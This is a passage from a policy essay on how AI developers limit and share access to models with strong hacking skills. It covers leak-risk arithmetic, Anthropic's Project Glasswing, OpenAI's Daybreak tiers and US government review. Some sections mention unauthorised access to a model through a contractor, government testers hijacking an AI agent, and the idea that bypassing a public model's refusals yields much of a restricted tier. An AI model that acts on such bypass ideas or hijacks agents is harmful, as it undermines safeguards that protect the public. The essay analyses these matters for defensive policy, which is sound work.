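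Wider sharing clearly increased how much one person could take. Most of the cables Manning copied had nothing to do with her work in Iraq. Snowden had worked as a system administrator, a job that can give someone access to documents they have no need to read. If each had been able to reach only the material their task required, they could still have leaked, but they would have had much less to leak, as in the calculation for ten compartments.

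The government narrowed access again after the first two leaks. The State Department disconnected its database of cables from the military's network in 2010, and in 2013 the NSA said it would cut its system administrators by about 90%. Some of the analysts who lost the cables had presumably found them useful, but nobody published an estimate of how much the change disrupted their work. Teixeira's supervisors noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and warned him, but he kept his access. Removing one person's access after the first warning would have disrupted far less work than closing a database.

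### The growth of the Mythos list

Anthropic's access list for Claude Mythos Preview began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. By the end of the month, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, added that the government and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair relations after a dispute over military use of the company's models.

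The White House objected partly on security grounds and partly because it was worried about computing power. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the president's AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. If capacity is short, each new partner slows down the defenders who already have the model, apart from any security risk. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about admitting more parties were continuing, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

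On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, well beyond the plan that the White House had opposed. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. This brought the total to about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how Anthropic widened defenders' access to the successor model, Mythos 5, in August, partly through cybersecurity firms that built it into their own services. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one tier of a larger programme that individual security teams could apply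 to join.

These totals count organisations, but the leak formula uses the number of people. If each of the first 50 organisations gave the model to 100 employees, the list had 5,000 people on it. At 200 organisations it would have had 20,000, and with a p of 0.1% at least one leak within 90 days would be almost certain. Contractors add more people. If each of the original 50 also relied on three suppliers, and 20 people at each supplier could reach the model, the list would have had 8,000 people instead of 5,000, and the chance of a leak within 90 days would have been 86% instead of 71%.

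A small group outside the access list used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission from the day it was announced, through a contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. The group reportedly said it was merely curious, and was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the announcement.

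David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, was not surprised that a group of hobbyists had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. He estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and said that the more people Anthropic added, the more likely the model was to reach the wrong person. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes his view that China had already breached the model. Lindner inferred this from the hobbyists' success and offered no direct evidence.

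The timing of the breach doesn't fit a constant rate. With 5,000 people and a p of 0.1%, the chance of a breach on any given day is about 1.4%, yet this one came on the day of the announcement. One event isn't enough to tell which assumption was wrong. The contractor may have been a much greater risk than the average person on the list, or the announcement may have prompted the attempt, since the group had formed to gather information about unreleased models. If the announcement did prompt it, the first days after an announcement are unusually dangerous, and a developer should check its contractors' access beforehand.

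Unauthorised use of a model is also easier to stop than a leak of information. As long as the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls, the company can cut off intruders' access, leaving them only what they have already produced. But nobody could make a partner's list of unpatched flaws secret again once it leaked.

### When one more member is worth admitting

The leak models leave out the benefits of a longer access list, such as the flaws that the Glasswing partners found and repaired. Within about a month, the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* reports that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, released five times as many patches as usual in its first monthly update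 after joining. Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox.

Some of these repairs depended on who was on the list. A power company or hospital supplier may have software that nobody else can inspect, so that software would go unexamined if the company were left out. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The twentieth company to search the same open-source library would probably add much less, because the earlier ones will have found most of what the model can find there.

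A new member's value also depends on whether it can help with the backlog of repairs, which ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* calls a bigger issue than discovery. A partner can shrink the backlog by bringing engineers to write patches, but it adds to the backlog if it only finds more flaws. For the same reason, a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may be a better addition than a large company that only uses it.

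One more person is worth admitting if the harm they are likely to prevent is greater than the harm they are likely to add. If H is the damage a leak would cause, the expected harm from adding one person to a list of N is approximately

p × t × exp(−pNt) × H

Suppose a leak would cause $1 billion of damage and the list has 50 people. With a p of 0.1%, the next person adds about 0.024 percentage points to the chance of a leak over 90 days, or about $240,000 of expected damage. That risk is worth taking for an engineer whose patches would prevent $1 million of damage, but not for an executive who only wants to stay informed. An organisation that gives access to 100 people adds about $24 million of expected damage, compared with about $1.2 million if it gives access to five. It may be worth admitting with five users but not with 100, so a developer should limit the number of users at each partner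 as well as the number of partners.

The rule can mislead a developer who applies it one person at a time. The exponential term shrinks as the list grows, because adding a person matters less when the secret will probably leak anyway. At 5,000 people, the next person adds only about $72,000 of expected damage, even though the list as a whole has a 71% chance of a leak. A developer should also compare the total benefit of several possible lists, such as lists of 50, 500 and 5,000 people, before considering individual names.

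The damage from a leak also falls over time, as defenders finish repairs and rivals catch up. In June Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps with fewer restrictions. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, a leak of this one matters much less. This decline supports starting with a short list and lengthening it on a schedule, roughly as Anthropic did. But Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, warned that more partners also meant "a larger blast radius if controls fail", which corresponds to a larger H in the formula.

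A developer can know only two of the rule's quantities in advance, t and N, and it knows N only if it asks every partner how many people, including contractors, can access the secret. Nobody has measured p for AI companies or their partners, and three old scandals are a poor basis for estimating it. Developers could begin to estimate it by recording lost devices, misdirected files and unauthorised logins per thousand people with access. The damage from a leak and the harm each member prevents are harder to estimate because both depend on attacks that may never happen.

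## How developers share results with other companies and chosen defenders

AI developers exchange reports of dangerous findings with one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and give selected defenders access to restricted models. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither has a general end date.

### Reports between rivals

In March 2025 all of the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers in their models. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the Forum's director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not list other developers, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

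The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and a report might identify the attacker or the method. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack software. If one company's testers found a series of prompts that got its model to plan work with a dangerous virus, the other five companies could try the prompts on their own models before an attacker did.

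The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The update doesn't give the number of reports or name any model that a member delayed or changed because of one. Its examples mostly concern weaknesses in safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether members warn each other about a dangerous new capability before announcing it.

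Most public information about members' use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers in breach of its owner's terms. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information about distillation through the Forum, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. Distillation is partly a safety problem, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But US officials estimate that it also costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, so the members had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. They have less reason to tell rivals about a finding that makes their own model look dangerous or shows that a new capability is within reach.

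The law may also discourage developers from sharing. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish information that companies gave it voluntarily. In an issue brief the month before, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described a briefing to a government agency about a new capability as an informal exchange, shaped by what both sides agree is useful to share, so a developer can choose to say nothing.

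The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Its public descriptions of the agreement don't mention a deadline for reporting a finding to other members or for telling anyone else. A recipient of a Forum report may therefore have to keep it confidential indefinitely, whereas a software vendor that receives a private report knows when the finder will publish.

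Meserole's testimony also suggests a drawback to keeping such exchanges private. He argued that the hacking skills of models like Mythos Preview followed a long trend and should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. If the companies could see the trend and policymakers couldn't, the companies had more time to prepare than the people responsible for power grids and hospitals.

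### The terms of Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, directly or through a cloud service, rather than sending them reports. It expected them to use the model to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

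The project's secrets had different time limits.

| What was restricted | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General lessons from the project | Public report within 90 days | First update after 45 days, on 22 May |
| Partners' findings | No published end date | Partners could share them more widely from May |
| Details of unpatched flaws | After a fix | Anthropic had published some by November |
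| Access to the model | When safeguards were strong enough | More partners in June, and three tiers for successor models in October |

Limits on sharing the partners' findings caused the most trouble. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the non-disclosure agreement stopped partners from telling other organisations about critical flaws they had found (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that used similar software, many of which might never get the model or be able to afford it. He accepted that the recipients would need vetting, and asked OpenAI to allow the same kind of sharing in its access programme.

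Anthropic revised the agreement in May. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says partners could now share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. An Anthropic spokeswoman said partners had originally asked for the agreements, and the company had adapted them as the programme matured. Both explanations may be true, since a partner wouldn't want others to publish flaws in its products before it could fix them.

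The strict version lasted only about five weeks, shorter than a 90-day embargo. But no preset deadline forced Anthropic to relax it. A congressman had complained, a national newspaper was following the story, and OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were offering rival models to some of the organisations that had been left out. A less famous secret would attract much less pressure. Glasswing shows that a developer can relax secrecy quickly, but gives little reason to expect developers to do so without a deadline.

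The revision also gave partners permission to share without requiring them to. A bank that warns its competitors about a flaw may have to admit that its own systems had it, and it gets nothing in return. Anthropic had asked partners to share information "to the extent they’re able", which left the decision to each partner. A stronger agreement would require partners to report any flaw in shared software to the software's maintainer within a few days, and to warn other users in general terms once a fix was available.

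### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare's staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

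The total of more than 10,000 serious flaws is harder to assess, because Anthropic did not publish an independent check of the partners' findings. It did publish one for its own search of open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and high or critical. If the same 62.4% applied to the partners' total, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would be serious. The true figure could be higher, since some partners may have checked their findings before counting them.

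Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total. Mozilla is the clearest case because it reported fixes as well as discoveries. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, and Microsoft expected its monthly patch batches to keep growing, but neither statement includes the share of known flaws that remained open.

Anthropic's update also covers Claude Security, a tool that was not restricted in this way and ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Open-source maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. The flaws patched with Claude Security may also have been easier. Even so, much defensive work evidently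 doesn't need the most dangerous model, and a developer can help many more defenders with a weaker one.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI admitted more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it began in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company added tiers in April, giving more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

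OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company reorganised the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and uses OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, such as writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and includes models trained for security.

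OpenAI uses separate filters to block suspicious requests for hacking help, and the model itself has learned to refuse some of them. At the August launch, Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, but the model still refused most of the riskiest requests. In OpenAI's test of such requests, which included bypassing logins and chaining exploits together, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

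Those percentages reflect how readily the models comply more than how skilled they are. The specialised model was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, ExploitGym. In a harder test, ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better at the standard length, though the gap narrowed when both models had more time. Approval for Red therefore seems mainly to give members a model that refuses less, and much of the skill was already in a model on general sale. Someone who found a reliable way around that model's refusals would get a good part of what Red members have, without having to apply.

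This makes the safeguards on the public version as important as the access list. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put Astra on sale but restricted its most dangerous functions. At launch, the model could review code for security problems but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring might have stopped some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse.

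A small group of "alpha testers" got the restricted functions first. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Daybreak Blue members were supposed to get the functions next. By late November, OpenAI's help page offered Astra with fewer refusals to Blue members only if their organisation also had approval for Red. Other Blue members got the same safeguards as the public. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, required Red itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a security model of the same name on 5 November, which required a separate approval in addition to Red.

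### How applicants get in

Anthropic moved towards a similar system in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and existing Glasswing members go into the highest.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity, description of the work, basic account security |
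| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and exploit writing | Proof of expertise, background checks, controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and aircraft software | Detailed review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Identity, intended use, risk |
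| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Case-by-case approval |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' security can qualify with public credit for finding a flaw, a recognised accreditation or full membership of an international forum of security teams. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.

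These checks establish applicants' identity and competence but give little evidence of their motives, and a certified tester with a clean record can still sell an exploit. Both companies therefore monitor use after approval. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

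The limit on users reduces the number of people who could leak or misuse the model. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations moved to Specialized Access and filled all 25 places, there would be about 5,000 users, compared with about 20,000 at 100 per organisation. If an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic switches off access for the whole organisation until it is back within the limit.

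Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards on in all three tiers, so approval for security work does not lift them. The closest comparison in the life sciences is IBBIS's archive of data on AI-designed toxins, which restricts access to files rather than to a model. IBBIS is independent of the researchers who made the finding, and applicants it rejects can contest its reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

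Neither company's published terms give an end date for any tier. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its service for software developers on 1 February 2027, but customers are meant to move to a newer restricted model, so access will stay restricted. The tier required for a given level of skill does change. The Blue tier already gives fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, while the later GPT-6.2 Sol requires the Red tier.

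A developer could set dates for those moves, for instance by promising to open a model's restricted functions to the next tier after six months unless it published evidence that the risk was still too high. It would then have to justify an extension, as officials did under the stricter classification orders. Downloadable models have recently been four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking skills, so a much longer restriction would probably do little to slow attackers.

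### What the public gets instead

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, but they can omit much of what they found. They may leave out a test, black out part of a section, give a total without the individual results, or postpone the report. Readers can ask about a blacked-out paragraph, but they won't know to ask about a test that was left out entirely. Developers should therefore at least list the tests they have withheld, with the reason for withholding each one and a date for reconsidering it.

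When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it described in detail one flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, because Google had fixed it. The flaw made the browser skip a safety check when converting a value to a whole number, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory. For unfixed flaws, OpenAI gave only a count and a type of product: at least five in "a popular mobile operating system", three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. Withholding the names was sensible, because naming the database, for example, would tell attackers where to search.

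The delayed system card is harder to justify. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability as high but not critical, and said it would publish a system card with more evaluations "at a later date". Approved customers could use the model before outsiders could examine the full evidence for the rating. It can be reasonable to withhold a description of a flaw until it is patched, but that isn't a reason to delay the rest of an evaluation.

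Anthropic's May update on Glasswing used totals and examples for a similar reason. The company explained that published flaws lag behind a model's abilities because most flaws must stay secret until users are safe. It promised much more detail once patches were widely deployed, and a technical analysis of the wolfSSL flaw within weeks. The totals gave the public an early idea of the model's strength, but readers had to take Anthropic's and its partners' counts on trust.

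Totals can also be ambiguous. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two accounts of OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. CyberScoop reported that GPT-6 Cyber had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities. TechCrunch reported that the effort had scanned for and prepared patches covering 948 potential issues, for $1.2 million. An exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw, but a potential issue may be harmless. According to CyberScoop, maintainers had already patched all the flaws, so OpenAI could publish enough detail to show which description is right.

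### Who gets chosen

Glasswing's named launch partners were mostly very large companies, and Gottheimer complained that the project had left out many vulnerable organisations of all sizes. The smallest ones may be in the most danger. Meserole told Congress that water suppliers, hospitals, energy companies and local governments with weak defences had often not been worth a skilled attacker's time, but that this would probably change as AI automated more of the work.

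In an essay for Aspen Digital, four employees of the American telecommunications company Comcast argue more broadly that no developer knows enough about every industry's equipment to choose well, so private selection will leave whole sectors exposed. It can also distort competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, sell security services and were named Glasswing partners. A rival without Mythos Preview might lose customers to them even if its staff are just as good. Excluded companies also can't tell whether the developer thought they were risky or irrelevant, or didn't know about them.

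The Comcast group proposes public rules modelled on those for disclosing software flaws. The rules would set out who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms. Companies would still keep technical details private, and the group does not want a new licensing system. Priority would go to organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology makes them unusually able to find important flaws. That test might well favour large infrastructure operators such as Comcast over a small-town hospital, so public rules alone would not resolve the complaint about size.

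Anthropic replies that starting with widely used software protects many people who never use the model. In June it added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said that more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers would follow. In August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

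OpenAI responds by admitting more defenders. It says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak and that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. But Fortune reports that the company sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives outsiders good reason to want clear criteria. OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large supplier can meet that test more easily than a local clinic, and an applicant rejected under it would find the decision hard to dispute.

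Anthropic's October rules define who is eligible much better than the original Glasswing list did. Volunteer maintainers and independent researchers can now apply for the lowest tier, and a small testing firm knows what evidence it needs for the next one. Anthropic still writes the rules and decides most cases, though the US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

Small organisations can also get help without joining an access list. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a programme from June that lets approved security vendors use OpenAI's models in the services they sell. Anthropic allows something similar, provided that the vendor's staff operate the model and review the results, and the customer never prompts it. A clinic could hire such a vendor to test its network, but it would still have to pay, and somebody would have to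 install the fixes.

Some security researchers complain that even approved defenders get too little access. According to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, they say Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their argument gets stronger as open models catch up with closed ones, because restricting the best closed model then hinders defenders more than attackers.

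## How developers share results with governments

Unlike a company's chosen partners, a government can respond to a dangerous finding by ordering its agencies to repair their systems or by stopping the developer from selling the model. The power to stop sales makes developers cautious about what they report. US federal policy mostly relies on developers to volunteer their findings, while California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for some kinds of reports.

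### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, defence officials and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks.

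The designation depends only on a model's hacking skills, so the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. A developer may never learn exactly why the NSA designated its model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an engineer without a clearance could not read the classified tests behind them.

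The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

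Under the order, the government could get a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could get it on 1 September, 91 days before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government a single week would still be within the framework. Many accounts, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and the law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), place the 30 days before the model's release in general, which readers will probably take to mean public release.

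After the government's 30-day head start, the developer can share the model with its partners, but nobody has to publish the test results or tell a software maintainer about a flaw. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and to rules on security, intellectual property and permitted use, which protect the developer against careless or dishonest officials. The order sets no expiry date for these protections, so a finding could stay secret long after the head start ends.

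Flaws can also reach maintainers through an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the order told the Treasury to form. Companies and infrastructure operators can work with agencies there to confirm software flaws and distribute patches. But the order doesn't require the government to send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds during early access. The NSA has a conflict of interest in reporting flaws because it also breaks into foreign computers, and a flaw is useful for that only until someone patches it.

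The government's head start can also delay other defenders. Open models are four to seven months behind in hacking skills, so thirty days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time before attackers can download something comparable. A hospital supplier on the partner list would lose those weeks, unless the developer would have spent them on its own tests anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft had a 90-day period, which would have used up between two-fifths and three-quarters of the four to seven months.

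### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. On 4 August officials told a handful of technology companies at a briefing that the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

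A few details came out anyway. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption that could become a serious gap in the vetting. If the threshold stays where it is, open models will probably cross it within months of the first closed one. Attackers could then download a model that has the same skills and that the government had no early access to.

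Neither the administration nor a company has to release the results of a review or say whether the company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive". His disclosure did not include the standard the model had to meet.

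Smaller developers had particular reason to complain because the White House previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones, as Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that doesn't know the rules can't prepare for a review before it sets a launch date, and has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it can't assess. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

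Other critics fear favouritism. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that without published criteria, people will suspect that a company won approval through its political connections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

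The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Trump administration's rules for AI model release (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

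The White House has not explained the secrecy, but a columnist at Semafor has defended it. The columnist argued that the government was hiding little, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In this view, the framework's real purpose is to show the government what AI developments are coming. The columnist reasoned that this knowledge could help the government attack and defend computer systems, so any government would want to keep it private.

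This is a good reason to hide test questions and results. If a developer trained a model on the questions, the benchmark would no longer measure skill, and a result might point attackers to an unpatched system. But it is a poor reason to hide the rules, because nobody could use the definition of a covered frontier model or the criteria for choosing partners to attack anything, as Homeland Security Newswire also argues. The government would also lose little by publishing the framework if the columnist is right about how little it contains.

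### Testing agreements

Governments were testing unreleased models well before the order. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, leading companies agreed to let the UK's new institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), test their models before release. This proved hard to arrange. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under these agreements, the institute would get major new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements.

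Government testers can get access that customers don't have. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had provided AISI with versions of its models that refused fewer requests, and with unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI had also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, CAISI's testers could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Once they were fixed, OpenAI could safely describe them in public, as with ordinary software flaws.

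The rules on publication are less clear. When the UK institute began work, the government said the institute would keep its methods confidential and publish a selection of results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive information. The announcement of the US agreements did not specify whether a developer could block a report or who would make the final decision. The institutes published some early results quickly. Their joint report on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about four weeks after the model's release in October 2024, and their joint report on OpenAI's o1 came out about two weeks after its release in December.

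The testers wrote those reports themselves, but sometimes the public gets only a short summary in the developer's system card, and the developer decides what to include. It would be better to separate the two kinds of clearance that a report may need. The developer could ask testers to remove trade secrets and details of unpatched flaws, and a government official could remove classified information. Neither should be able to remove the overall conclusion. If the developer had 30 days to object, the testers would know when they could publish the rest.

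The classified benchmark could make joint reports harder to produce. In 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to cooperate on tests, but O'Brien and colleagues noted that it was still unclear what information the institutes could legally share. If the NSA's results are classified, British testers may need special permission to see them, even when they have tested the same model.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

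Testing agreements cover a few companies and what government testers find. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a system that could also take reports from employees, contractors and independent researchers. After interviewing 66 experts, they proposed a coordinating office within the US government. Their example is a company that discovers, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure.

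1. The company reports the finding to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator decides what kind of danger it is and passes the report to the agency in charge of that danger, in this case CISA.
3. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens security around the model and restricts its use.
4. Federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that the operators can patch them.
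5. A year later, a hostile country develops an equally capable model, but its attacks have little effect.

The fourth step looks harder now than it did in 2024, given the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software.

A lead agency would run a working group with companies and outside experts for each kind of danger. The Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons, for example. The coordinator would handle findings with no obvious lead agency, such as evidence that a model can copy itself to other computers without permission, until it found an agency to take them. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

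O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The annual budget would be less than a tenth of the $100 million in free use that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners. Because an office that collects the most dangerous findings from every developer would be an obvious target for spies, O'Brien and colleagues want it to take in only what it needs to sort the reports. For a hacking capability, that might mean the test scores and a description of the method, but no working exploits.

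The proposal also addresses why people might not report findings. Companies worry that officials will leak trade secrets, and employees may have signed nondisclosure agreements. Researchers could also get into trouble by confirming a finding. For example, if a model worked out classified information about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it might break the Atomic Energy Act by receiving the answer. The coordinator would set up a channel for whistleblowers and arrange legal protection for people who report.

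The Treasury's clearinghouse under the June order has a similar name to the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose, but it handles only software flaws. The coordinator would handle evidence about what models can do, including evidence that a model could help someone design a biological virus, which the clearinghouse does not cover.

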